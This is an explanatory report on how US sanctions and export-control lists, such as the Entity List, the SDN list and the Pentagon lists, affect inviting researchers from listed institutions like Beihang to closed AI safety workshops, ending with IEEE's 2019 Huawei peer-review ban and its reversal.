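# Engaging individual scientists versus their institutions under sanctions and entity listings

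## What do sanctions and entity lists restrict, and whom do they name?

Sanctions and export-control lists are public registers of people and organisations with whom a government restricts trade, payments or cooperation. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons technology away from rivals and to punish conduct they object to. Most of those listed are companies, but the lists also include universities and laboratories, among them several of China's leading engineering schools. Scientists at these institutions publish, review papers and travel to conferences, so scientific bodies abroad have to decide how to treat them.

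Suppose the organiser of an AI safety workshop in Boston wants to invite a machine-learning researcher from Beihang University in Beijing. She finds the university in the Consolidated Screening List, a US government database that combines several departments' restricted-party lists. She can't tell from the match alone what is restricted, because that depends on which list the university is on. She may only have to avoid sharing certain documents, or she may need the Treasury's permission to pay for her guest's hotel room. The researcher may not be named on any list.

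Her workshop may be a Track II dialogue, an unofficial meeting of experts from rival countries on a matter their governments may later negotiate. The participants cannot commit anyone, so much of the meeting's value depends on whom they can reach at home. This is one reason organisers want guests from institutions close to the state.

### The Entity List

Beihang is on the Entity List. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this list under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the list began in 1997 as a warning to exporters about parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. BIS has since widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

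Anyone who wants to send a listed party an item covered by its entry must first apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS most commonly starts from a presumption of denial. Items include goods, software and technical information. Some entries cover every item subject to the EAR and others a narrower set, so the organiser has to read the entry itself.

The licence rule does not forbid emailing or inviting a listed party. BIS says a US company can have dealings with one, but that every such transaction carries a "red flag", a warning sign that calls for extra checks. The agency does not prohibit purchases from listed parties, and the EAR do not in themselves stop a bank from wiring money to one. The difficulty for scientists is that they meet to exchange technical information, which counts as an item.

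Caltech's *Foreign Universities Sanctioned by the U.S. Government* (2024) names listed universities besides Beihang, including Harbin Institute of Technology, Tianjin University, Sichuan University and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, each with a licence requirement for all items subject to the EAR. BIS has since added others, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025.

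How far an entry reaches beyond the organisation it names is less settled. An entry covers the listed organisation's branches and operating divisions because they are part of it. It has traditionally not covered a legally separate subsidiary, unless the subsidiary acts as a front. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, that automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any entity at least 50 percent owned by listed parties (BIS, 2025). Their stakes are added together, and National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed parties that hold 30 and 20 percent. BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs through 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, a name search will no longer be enough to screen a guest from, for example,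 a start-up majority-owned by a listed university.

### Technology, deemed exports and published information

Whether a conversation with the Beihang researcher needs a licence depends on three terms in the EAR.

*Technology* is information needed to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. One example is an unpublished engineering file on how to manufacture an advanced AI chip.

A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export. If an engineer in Boston opens that chip file on her screen for a visiting Chinese researcher, she has exported it to China under the law. Whether she needs a licence ordinarily depends on the visitor's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, but if the visitor works for a listed institution, the institution's licence requirement can apply too.

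The EAR do not control *published information*, which is information that its owner has made available to the public without restriction. A paper on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) is published once its authors have posted it on an open website, and the EAR then do not restrict the organiser from discussing it with anyone.

A related exclusion covers fundamental research, roughly research whose results the researchers are free to publish. BIS says that companies may run joint projects with universities on the Entity List if the work stays within fundamental research. But data that goes into the project may still be subject to the EAR, and the exclusion lapses once a laboratory, company or researcher restricts publication of the results or methods.

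Whether the material in a session has been published matters more than its topic. A talk on a published method for testing dangerous capabilities raises no Entity List problem, but a slide with unpublished details of the computing cluster used for those tests might. Even ordinary unpublished technology can require a licence where an entry covers all items subject to the EAR, as Beihang's does.

### The SDN list

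The invitation would face much broader restrictions if Beihang were on the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN list), which the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers. OFAC freezes the property of those it lists and forbids US persons (citizens, permanent residents, US organisations and anyone on US soil) to deal with them, unless OFAC authorises it or an exemption applies. Caltech describes this as a ban on dealings in general, including financial transactions. While the Entity List restricts what someone may send to a listed party, an SDN listing also covers services and payments in either direction, so a waived conference fee or a plane ticket can be a violation.

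Few universities are on it. Caltech's examples are all Iranian: Malek Ashtar University of Technology, Imam Hossein University and Baqiyatallah University of Medical Sciences.

A party can be on both the OFAC and BIS lists. In that case, BIS still requires its own authorisation for items subject to the EAR, even if OFAC has licensed or exempted the transaction.

### Naming an institution and naming a person

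The Entity List and the SDN list can include individuals and organisations. When BIS put Tianjin University on the Entity List, the thousands of people who teach and work there did not become listed persons.

Sanctions can also name individual scientists. The UN Security Council listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, an Iranian physicist, in an annex to Resolution 1747 in March 2007 as a senior scientist of Iran's defence ministry, and the United States added him to the SDN list in July 2008. Such a listing applies to the person, so US persons would still have had to avoid dealing with him if he had resigned and joined an unlisted civilian university.

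In 2005 the United States blocked Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Center, the government agency behind the country's chemical weapons. In April 2017, after the sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun, the Treasury added 271 of the centre's employees by name, citing their expertise in chemistry and related fields or their work for the weapons programme. The Treasury would have had little reason to name them if the 2005 listing had already made every employee a blocked person.

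When a university is listed, BIS also applies the licence requirement to its employees, though generally not to its students. This restriction is based on employment and mostly ends when the person leaves the university. BIS allows US companies to hire former employees of a listed university, with extra checks.

### The two lists of Chinese military companies

Two other US lists have confusingly similar names, and neither forbids contact. The first is OFAC's Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. Under an executive order President Biden signed in June 2021, US persons may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on it. The Treasury added SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for facial recognition, in December 2021. That listing limits what an American pension fund can hold but does not affect whether an American professor can share a panel with a SenseTime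 researcher.

The Pentagon's own list is named after Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. DLA Piper (2026) explains that Section 1260H only requires the Pentagon to publish names, whereas the Treasury's programme grew out of an older statute, Section 1237, which let the President use emergency economic powers against "Communist Chinese military companies". The older arrangement restricted investors more. After the electronics maker Xiaomi was put on an earlier Pentagon list in January 2021, US persons faced limits on buying or holding its stock until a court removed the designation that May, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US judge’s halt to Pentagon's 'military company' label on WuXi AppTec*).

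The Section 1260H list now carries some restrictions of its own. In June 2026 the Pentagon expanded it to 188 entities, adding 65 and removing 10, according to Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026). Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) reports that from 30 June 2026 the department generally may not sign, renew or extend procurement contracts with listed companies or companies they control, and that a ban on buying their products through third parties follows in 2027. These rules apply to the Pentagon's purchasing and place no duty on a private workshop organiser.

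The label "military company" is also broader than it sounds. The additions include Alibaba and Baidu, both of which develop large AI models. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists each of them for an indirect affiliation with the commission that supervises China's state-owned enterprises and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The same notice covers AVIC, a state group whose subsidiaries build combat aircraft. An organiser therefore can't tell from a listing whether a guest's employer does defence work.

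James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, blocked enforcement of the Pentagon's designation of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec as a Chinese military company, saying the government lacked evidence for it. The Pentagon took the company off the list on 9 November 2026, according to CNA's *Wuxi Apptec removed from Pentagon list of chinese military companies*. Listing is not a formal sanction, but Boasberg compared it to "a scarlet letter" and noted that customers had cancelled contracts and moved to competitors, according to NDTV's *US Court Bars Pentagon From Adding WuXi AppTec To China Military List*. Global Times says the effect on business was small, citing a 38.9 percent rise in first-half revenue. That figure is weak evidence, since the designation came only three weeks before the half-year ended.

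### The Pentagon's list of research institutions

The Pentagon list that matters most to academics is probably the one under Section 1286 of the fiscal 2019 defence act. It names foreign universities and institutes that the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) judges to be a threat to the security of the research it funds. ClearanceJobs (2026) counts 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran in the July 2026 update. The new names include Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*, which calls both civilian universities.

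Since fiscal 2026, US universities may not spend Defense Department money on fundamental research in collaboration with a listed institution. The ban explicitly covers work with individuals affiliated with such an institution and work that uses its equipment, according to UNC Charlotte's *Faculty researchers encouraged to review updated federal research restrictions*. AAU's *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024), a summary by the association of leading US research universities, notes that the department can grant waivers.

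This ban targets fundamental research, which the EAR do not restrict. A joint paper between a Boston professor and a colleague at Fudan may need no export licence but still be prohibited if a Pentagon grant funds the professor's share. The department now also looks beyond the Section 1286 list. Its 2026 rules for reviewing grant applications combine 13 federal lists, up from four a year earlier, into a single set of "prohibited entity lists", according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. These include the Entity List, so the rules also cover universities on it, such as Beihang.

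The department has started to enforce this. On 17 August 2026 it ordered 30 US universities to review their ties with such institutions and report by 31 August. To be eligible for future federal research funding, they must complete a full audit and, where necessary, end "problematic partnerships" (Department of War, 2026). A workshop without joint research seems to fall outside the funding ban as written, but a university that has just gone through such an audit may not want to rely on that distinction.

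### Lists outside the United States

The European Union and the United Kingdom run separate sanctions lists, and a person or organisation on one may not be on the other. Both freeze the assets of those listed and forbid anyone under their jurisdiction to provide them with money or other economic resources. Listed individuals often face a travel ban as well. A host in Brussels or London who pays the fare of a guest listed there would therefore breach the asset freeze, but the freeze does not prohibit conversation itself. The EU's Russia sanctions also include a list of organisations to which exporters may send dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) only under much tighter rules. That list resembles the Entity List more closely than the asset-freeze lists do.

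China has built counterparts to the American lists. Its export control list bars shipments of dual-use goods to named foreign organisations, and its "unreliable entity" list restricts their business with China. In April 2025 Beijing put 16 US entities on the export control list and 11 on the unreliable entity list. It then suspended those measures under the trade truce, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026). Most of these targets are defence and technology firms, but in March 2021 Beijing also sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin and, by name, individual European scholars, whom it barred from entering China.

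The table sets out the five US lists as they stood in November 2026.

| List | Issuing body | What is restricted | Are employees mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS, Commerce Department | Sending items subject to the EAR, including technology, without a licence | Yes: BIS applies the employer's licence requirement to employees, but generally not to students |
| SDN list | OFAC, Treasury | Nearly all dealings by US persons, including payments and services | Only those whom OFAC names individually |
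| Chinese military-industrial companies list | OFAC, Treasury | Buying and selling publicly traded securities | No |
| Section 1260H list | Department of War | The department's own procurement contracts | No: the statute excludes natural persons from its definition of a military company |
| Section 1286 list | Department of War | The department's funding of US universities for joint fundamental research | Yes: the funding ban covers work with affiliated individuals |

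## What does US law allow a host to do with someone who works for a listed institution?

The organiser in Boston may invite the Beihang researcher, feed him and seat him next to an engineer from an American AI company. Her legal risk starts when someone at the table gives him unpublished technical information. BIS addresses his situation in question 28 of its Entity List FAQs, which covers whether Americans can do business with a listed organisation's employee who has entered the United States.

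BIS does not stop anyone from selling or giving goods to someone who works for a listed institution while he is in the United States, so the organiser could give every guest a tablet computer. But if the engineer shows him source code or explains technology that is subject to the EAR, she may need a deemed export licence, and Beihang's entry would require one.

A visitor who takes the tablet home is exporting it and needs a licence. The organiser also breaks the rules if, when she gave it to him, she knew he meant to leave with it and had no licence. The same applies to software other than source code, such as a compiled program on a memory stick.

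Moving the workshop to Singapore would not help much, because BIS says releasing controlled technology or source code outside the United States to a listed organisation's foreign employee may also require authorisation.

US export rules can treat a professor at a listed university differently from his doctoral student. BIS does not apply the university's restrictions to its students, because they are not "an integral part" of the university and do not owe it the legal duty of loyalty that an employee does. Suppose a speaker explains an unpublished test method that is subject to the EAR but not sensitive enough to appear on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of sensitive items. Exporters call such items EAR99, and most of them can go to China without a licence. The speaker would need a licence to explain the method to the professor but usually not to the student, although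 BIS regards the student's enrolment as a red flag.

The professor's own presentation is much less of a problem for the host. BIS has no jurisdiction over imports, so a Chinese scientist who describes his own unpublished work to Americans does not trigger Entity List restrictions, though China's export-control and secrecy laws may limit what he can say. An American who responds with an unpublished improvement from her company's laboratory may well trigger the Entity List restrictions.

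### What the export rules leave out

Most of what scientists tell each other at conferences falls outside the EAR because it is excluded as either published information or fundamental research. The two exclusions have different tests, and a closed workshop that fails one can often qualify under the other.

The rule on published information, as it stands in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online edition of the regulation, gives five examples of how technology or software becomes public:

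- anyone can subscribe to it or buy it
- a library or other public collection holds it
- speakers distribute it without limit at a conference "generally accessible to the interested public"
- someone posts it on an open website or spreads it publicly in another form
- its author submits it for publication or presentation, intending it to become public if accepted

The last item lets an author send an unpublished manuscript to co-authors, editors and reviewers, at home or abroad, and to the organisers of open conferences. Under a question and answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an author did not need a licence to send a paper to a foreign journal's editors for review. BIS has since removed the regulation's questions and answers, but the current text keeps the principle and does not exclude editors or reviewers who work for listed institutions.

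The organiser's invitation-only workshop doesn't qualify as an open conference, because she chose the guests by name and other interested people could not attend. American universities often apply a more detailed test. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* requires that all technically qualified members of the public be eligible to attend and that attendees be free to take notes. The IEEE, the engineers' professional society, has also distinguished between open and closed meetings.

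That more detailed test comes from an older version of the regulation, which BIS replaced in 2016. The older version also let organisers limit attendance if they admitted the first people to apply or selected applicants for their scientific competence. An organiser who published a call for participation and picked the best-qualified applicants would therefore have a fair argument that her workshop was open, but she would have no such argument if she used a private guest list. The EAR recognise open conferences anywhere in the world, while the State Department's separate rules on weapons technology recognise only those held in the United States, as the Chattanooga page notes. A session on military systems would therefore need its own legal check.

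But public information does not become controlled when it is discussed in private. Researchers who posted a paper online in March can repeat all of it to the Beihang professor in a private meeting in June.

The exclusion for fundamental research does not depend on the venue. Section 734.8 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) excludes technology from the EAR if it arises from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A university team with four-month-old results and no paper yet can probably present them at the closed workshop, as long as no sponsor can stop the team from publishing.

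Industry researchers have a harder time meeting that last condition. The regulation allows a short delay while a company protects its patents, and it lets a sponsor check that a paper does not accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. A general right to veto publication exceeds these exceptions. If an AI company withholds its evaluation results, they are subject to the EAR until the company lifts the restriction. The easiest remedy is for the company to clear the talk for unrestricted publication before its employee gives it.

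The exclusion does not cover research inputs, so a university could share the findings of a joint safety study with Beihang but still need a licence to send it a company's confidential test data.

The organiser can also rely on the published-information rule for drafts. It covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that its author submits to "researchers conducting fundamental research", with the intention of making it public if a journal or conference accepts it. A draft being prepared for a conference seems to fit if its readers do fundamental research themselves, but a slide deck that its author has no plan to release does not qualify.

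The workshop's confidentiality rules can undermine all of this. Many closed dialogues let participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, which protects the speakers and still lets the technical content circulate. If the organiser instead marks the slides "do not distribute", the speaker will have a harder time showing that she meant to publish them.

### Talks that contain no technology

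Some conversations need no exclusion because they contain no technology. Discussions of whether two governments should warn each other of a serious AI accident, which capabilities companies should refuse to build, or who should inspect them do not explain how to build or run anything.

BIS's *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) points out that technology can be oral as well as written. A policy discussion can therefore become a release. For example, suppose someone says that companies should monitor their models for attempts to copy themselves, the Beihang professor asks how that would work, and an engineer describes her employer's unpublished detection system in enough detail to build one. The moderator should interrupt her before she gives that much detail.

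I expect these rules to permit most of an AI safety dialogue. The exception is information that safety researchers have good reason to keep private. For example, a test set that measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could itself help someone make one, and developers could spoil it by training on the questions. The EAR restrict showing it privately to one trusted colleague at Beihang but not posting it online, even though showing it privately is more cautious.

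### Two exemptions BIS wrote for Huawei

BIS has already faced two cases where cutting off a listed party from technical information harmed American interests. Both resulted from its decision in May 2019 to put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List. Huawei's engineers sat on the committees that write technical standards, and its equipment was running in American networks.

American companies did not know whether they could still speak in standards meetings that Huawei attended, and BIS's 2022 rule describes the agency's attempts to reassure them. A temporary licence in May 2019 allowed work on standards for 5G mobile networks. BIS dropped that provision in August because it had decided that the existing rules were enough. It also issued an advisory opinion on published information, but later withdrew the opinion. In June 2020 it exempted the release of some low-level technology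 to Huawei for standards work. Most commenters said the exemption had not settled the matter, since other listed parties might also be members of a standards body. In September 2022 BIS extended the exemption to cover everyone on the Entity List.

The 2022 exemption applied only if the technology or software was low-level or concerned cryptography, the release served a standards-related activity, and the participants intended to publish the standard. BIS reasoned that losing American influence over standards would threaten national security more than a limited release of low-level technology to listed parties.

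The exemption still left other export controls in place, including controls on particular end uses and end users. WTTL's trade newsletter report *Standards Export Control Rule Published* explains that BIS then concluded those controls were also driving Americans out of legitimate standards work. In July 2024, BIS revised the provision again in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024). Certain technology and software now falls outside the EAR altogether when someone releases it for standards work and the standard is public or meant to become public, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024).

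I think an AI safety dialogue could use this for a session on drafting a voluntary protocol for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. In 2022, BIS defined a standard as a document for common and repeated use that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or processes and that nobody is obliged to follow. Such a protocol fits that definition. BIS also replaced its earlier definition of a "standards organization" with a definition of the activity, so a group of experts who draft a protocol at a workshop might qualify without belonging to an official committee.

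The exemption would be especially useful because only the finished standard has to be public, while the information participants exchange as they write it can remain unpublished. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, says in its guidance *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”* that companies complained to BIS because they were uncertain about these exchanges.

BIS said in 2022 that a one-to-one discussion unrelated to standards work would still need a licence. Labelling a general exchange about safety "towards a standard" doesn't make it standards work. BIS also asked the public that year whether the standards exemption was broad enough for artificial intelligence, so it had evidently not settled the question. An organiser who wants to rely on the exemption for sensitive material should first ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

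The exemption for security research looks at first like the closer parallel. When BIS let Huawei's temporary licence expire in August 2020, it made permanent the part covering cybersecurity research and the disclosure of vulnerabilities. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) reports companies' arguments that phones without security patches expose their owners, that a weak device endangers the network around it, and that fixing a flaw takes cooperation among manufacturers, software developers and network operators, "including Huawei". BIS agreed that the Entity List should not impede this work.

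The same argument applies to some AI safety information. If an American laboratory finds a way to make a widely used Chinese model ignore its safeguards, users everywhere are better off if the developer hears about it. But BIS wrote this exemption only for Huawei and its listed affiliates. The laboratory could at best try to use the exemption to report a security flaw in a Huawei system, not to send unpublished details to Beihang or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

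Extending the security exemption to all listed parties, as BIS did with standards, would be a fairly small formal change, but it would be harder to draft than the original exemption. A vulnerability report about a router helps the manufacturer repair the router, whereas a detailed report on how a model fails may also help its developer make the model more capable.

### When the employer is on the SDN list

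The EAR exclusions do not determine what the organiser can do with a guest from Malek Ashtar University of Technology, the Iranian institution on the SDN list. An SDN listing also covers services, so even a policy discussion can raise a sanctions question. Iranian guests also fall under the wider US embargo on Iran, which has its own restrictions and permissions.

Congress has barred the president from using emergency economic powers to stop the import or export of informational materials, such as books, films and journals. OFAC reads this exemption as covering works that are already complete at the time of the transaction, so the organiser can send the Malek Ashtar researcher a published paper. If she commissions a new paper from him or reworks his draft, she can't assume the exemption applies.

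Working for a blocked organisation doesn't make a person blocked, but the ban extends to indirect dealings with the organisation. OFAC similarly warns Americans not to enter into a contract that a blocked individual has signed, even if he signed for a company that is not blocked. When a professor who is not blocked signs a cooperation agreement for a blocked university, the university is still the party to the agreement. A host would take less legal risk by inviting him by name, signing nothing with the university and sending no money through it.

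For some years OFAC was stricter about who could join a conversation. The Foundation for Global Political Exchange, an American non-profit, runs small-group discussions in the Middle East and North Africa at which journalists, officials and others question thirty to forty of a country's leading political figures. In 2022 OFAC told the foundation that it could not lawfully include five prominent Lebanese political figures in an event planned for Beirut in January 2023. Three were under US sanctions themselves, and the other two were only members of a sanctioned organisation.

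The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, sued on the foundation's behalf in December 2023. According to the Knight Institute's *The Foundation for Global Political Exchange v. Department of the Treasury*, the suit argued that OFAC had exceeded its powers and violated the First Amendment. The parties settled in November 2024, and OFAC reversed itself, making clear that US sanctions law does not prohibit including sanctioned speakers in events like the one in Beirut.

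The two members' case is the most relevant to scientists, because their position resembles that of an unlisted professor at a listed university. OFAC had treated their affiliation as enough reason to exclude them, but later reversed itself. The reversal was broader than the two members needed, since it also covered the three people who were themselves sanctioned.

A host should still be careful about how much she relies on it. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the First Amendment protects such meetings. OFAC set out its new position in a letter of 8 November 2024 (Knight Institute, *11/8/24 Letter from OFAC*, 2024). The dispute was about political discussion in Beirut. It is quite different for a scientist to help a weapons laboratory with its software at a closed technical session, and OFAC could still call that a service. I also wouldn't assume that permission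 to include a speaker covers his fee or flight.

Some evidence suggests that the more liberal view has survived a change of government. The Trump administration has conceded that American researchers may engage with a sanctioned United Nations official, according to the Knight Institute.

### Guests from companies a listed institution owns

BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS issued the latest extension on 5 November 2026, four days before the original suspension ran out. The firm says BIS can bring the rule back without further notice and hasn't said whether it will change the text first. It advises companies to update their ownership checks now.

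An organiser planning a meeting in February 2027 would therefore need to check a guest's employer when she sends the invitation and again shortly before he travels. A researcher at a start-up wholly owned by Beihang could come in December as the employee of an unlisted company. If BIS lets the rule take effect in January, his employer will be subject to Beihang's restrictions, and presumably he will be too.

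The rule depends on ownership, as National Law Review explains, so it would not automatically cover a laboratory where Beihang appoints the director but owns only 40 percent. It would also exclude companies established in the United States, even if a listed party owns them entirely. OFAC already applies a similar 50 percent test to the SDN list, and the trade truce has not suspended that test.

### Why hosts refuse more than the law does

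In practice, the organiser's own university may restrict her more than the law does. Stony Brook University's *Conferences, Meetings, Seminars ("Events")* requires its export control staff to review any event that is not open, and any event on a "critical or emerging technology", a category in which the US government includes artificial intelligence. On that wording, an AI workshop would need a review even if the authors had published every slide. The EAR do not require this review.

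A review does not always end in refusal, and a good compliance officer may well save a workshop by suggesting that a speaker post her paper first. But a review takes time, and the easiest way to avoid one is not to invite the guest from the listed university. The Chattanooga test has a similar effect, because under it hosts must meet a more detailed definition of an open conference than the current regulation contains.

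Some institutions have cut ties before the government told them to. In April 2019, a month before BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, MIT announced that it would not accept new engagements with the company or renew existing ones, citing federal investigations of Huawei. Some scientific bodies have gone further, then reversed their decisions. The IEEE did so after barring Huawei employees from peer review in 2019, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did so after tying paper submissions to sanctions in 2026.

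The best evidence that such caution can do damage comes from BIS, the export control agency. In its 2022 rule on standards, BIS acknowledged that companies had limited their participation because they did not know which listed parties were involved or whether they needed a licence, which it considered bad for national security. It had to widen the exemption twice because companies stayed away rather than test what it allowed.

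Hosts' caution is understandable. Violating the EAR can bring civil or criminal penalties, and OFAC can fine people who didn't know they were breaking the rules. Universities also have federal grants to protect, especially since the Department of War ordered 30 of them to review their foreign ties. A compliance officer won't be fined for turning a guest away, and an organiser can't control what an engineer says over dinner. But I think hosts go wrong when they treat the whole person as controlled, because under the law they mostly need to look at what he will be told.

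### A two-day workshop

Suppose the Boston workshop is closed to the public and has 25 guests, including the Beihang professor. The first day covers policy and published results, and the second covers unpublished evaluation methods and code. The organiser has asked speakers to send her their slides three weeks ahead.

In the policy discussion, the guests consider when a company should tell foreign counterparts that one of its models has behaved dangerously. The professor can take part fully because nobody is sharing technology. The organiser asks the moderator to stop anyone who starts to explain how a company's internal monitoring works.

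**Published results.** Two researchers present papers posted on their websites. The EAR do not restrict the papers, whoever is listening, but answers to questions may include unpublished technology. For example, the professor might ask how one team set up the computing cluster for its experiments when that isn't in the paper. The speaker can answer if the information comes from fundamental research that she is free to publish. She should decline if it comes from a company that keeps such details confidential.

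**Unpublished evaluation methods.** The classification depends on the speaker. A university team explains a new way to detect whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. The team plans to submit a paper in the autumn and no sponsor can block it, so its talk should fall under fundamental research. If an engineer from an AI company presents her employer's internal method for the same problem, which the company has decided not to publish, her talk is subject to the EAR. She would need a licence even if the method is ordinary enough to be EAR99, and BIS would probably refuse it.

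The organiser can ask the company to clear the engineer's talk for publication, ask the professor to skip it, or cut it from the programme. If the session's real purpose is to write a common testing protocol that the group will publish, she can ask a lawyer whether the standards exemption applies. She should ask before the meeting, while she can still state that purpose in the programme.

One speaker shows a testing program whose source code is published on a public website, so the professor can read it, run it and take it home. The EAR have special provisions for some encryption software. Another speaker opens a private repository on her screen. If the professor can read the source code, she has released it to him, which requires a licence. She could instead let him type questions into the finished program and see the results without showing him how it works.

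A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have placed a specific control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded it in a new rule released on 16 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Giving unpublished weights to the Beihang professor is still not safe, because they may be software or technology subject to the EAR, and his employer's entry covers such items whether or not they are on a special list. The new rule also restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that provide very large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. A workshop exercise on a few rented processors would be far below its threshold.

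The table compares the professor with a guest from Malek Ashtar, assuming that the guest is not on the SDN list himself. It does not cover the wider embargo on Iran.

| Session | Beihang employee (Entity List) | Malek Ashtar employee (SDN list) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy discussion | No licence, if no one explains unpublished technology | Closest to the discussions OFAC accepted in 2024; check travel and fees separately |
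| Published results | No licence for the published content | The exemption for informational materials covers the existing paper; individual advice may be a service |
| Unpublished university methods | No licence if the team is free to publish | Ask OFAC first, since the EAR exclusion does not lift sanctions |
| Unpublished company methods | Licence needed, unless the company clears them for publication or the standards exemption applies | Ask OFAC first; BIS may require its own licence |
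| Public source code | No licence, with exceptions for some encryption software | Ask OFAC before giving help or training |
| Private source code or weights | Licence needed if subject to the EAR | Ask OFAC first; BIS may require its own licence |

For the Beihang professor, only one company talk and one demonstration are difficult, perhaps two hours out of two days. The organiser can schedule both for the last afternoon, after he has left for the airport. The American speakers will still meet him at dinner on the first evening, so she sends them a one-page note beforehand about what they should not discuss with him.

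## Why did IEEE bar Huawei employees from peer review in 2019, and why did it reverse?

IEEE calls itself the world's largest professional society for engineers. In 2019 it had over 422,000 members in more than 160 countries and published around 200 journals, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Scholars Protest as Trade Tensions Spill Into Academia* (2019). A few of those journals' reviewers and editors worked for Huawei. When BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, IEEE had to decide whether Huawei engineers could still read other people's unpublished manuscripts. It first decided that they could not, then reversed that decision eleven days later.

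### From the listing to the reversal

IEEE's lawyers dealt first with technical standards, which were the easier case because the IEEE Standards Association develops them in public sessions open to anyone who pays the fee or meets its participation criteria. Three days after the listing, the society's general counsel circulated ground rules for standards meetings in Muirhead's *IEEE Standards Association Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity* (2019). BIS's temporary licence for 5G standards work followed on 20 May and mentioned IEEE by name.

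On 22 May IEEE (2019) issued a statement on its other activities. IEEE warned volunteers that breaking the EAR could lead to large fines or prison, and that even an email or a conversation could count as an export. Huawei's employees could remain members, submit papers, speak at open conferences and help plan them. They could not join closed technical discussions or see other people's manuscripts before IEEE had accepted them. A Huawei engineer could act as "editor or peer reviewer" only after acceptance, when the journal had already made the decision that reviews are meant to inform. IEEE published a set of frequently asked questions (FAQs) on 24 May.

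The public row began on 28 May, when IEEE emailed its journal editors that it feared "severe legal implications" if they kept using Huawei scientists as reviewers (Mervis, 2019, *In reversal, science publisher IEEE drops ban on using Huawei scientists*). Huawei employees could stay on editorial boards but could not handle papers until the government lifted its restrictions.

Screenshots spread on Chinese social media within hours. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from her IEEE editorial boards until the society restored "our common professional integrity". Liu Yiqun, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, also resigned, according to Yicai Global's *Leading Chinese Scholars Quit IEEE Board Amid Huawei Review Ban*. He wrote that if IEEE would not be free of politics, he would be free of IEEE. Zhou Zhihua, who headed Nanjing University's new AI college, said the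 ban would mostly hurt the international academic community.

Critics also worried about Huawei's influence over what gets published. 轩窗 (2019) reported on the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi that some people in the industry thought authors friendly to the company would now find it harder to get their papers through review.

IEEE confirmed the restriction on 29 May and said it would tell members if the government clarified how the rules applied to peer review. The next day the China Computer Federation, the country's leading computer science society, said it would "temporarily suspend communications and cooperation" with IEEE's Communications Society (Zhao, 2019, *China's Leading Computer Science Research Group Tells Members to Stay Away From*). The federation advised its members not to submit papers there. It also said it would remove some IEEE journals from its own list (Meng, *China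 computer research body cuts ties with IEEE in protest*). It complained that an international academic body had restricted its members on the basis of "local law".

IEEE's president-elect, Toshio Fukuda, joined the critics on 31 May. He told China Youth Daily that he hadn't known how IEEE reached the decision, and that the decision violated the "fundamental values of the academic community", according to Sixth Tone.

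On Sunday 2 June, ten Chinese societies, including the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, published a joint protest against "the politicization of academic communication" (Ma, 2019, *Chinese academic institutions oppose IEEE's ban on Huawei-funded experts*). That evening in the United States (already Monday in China), IEEE's president, José Moura, emailed members to say that Huawei employees could review and edit again.

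### Whom IEEE's rules covered

The Entity List named Huawei but not the engineers who reviewed for IEEE, so IEEE needed its own category for people. Its first attempt, in the May statement, was confusing. Most of the statement's rules cover what "a Listed Person" may do, and IEEE defined that term as a company, institution or individual on the Entity List. Taken literally, these rules allowed Huawei itself to attend conferences but not to review papers. IEEE stated only in the introduction that the guidance also applied to a listed party's employees and to anyone the party "directly paid or otherwise sponsored".

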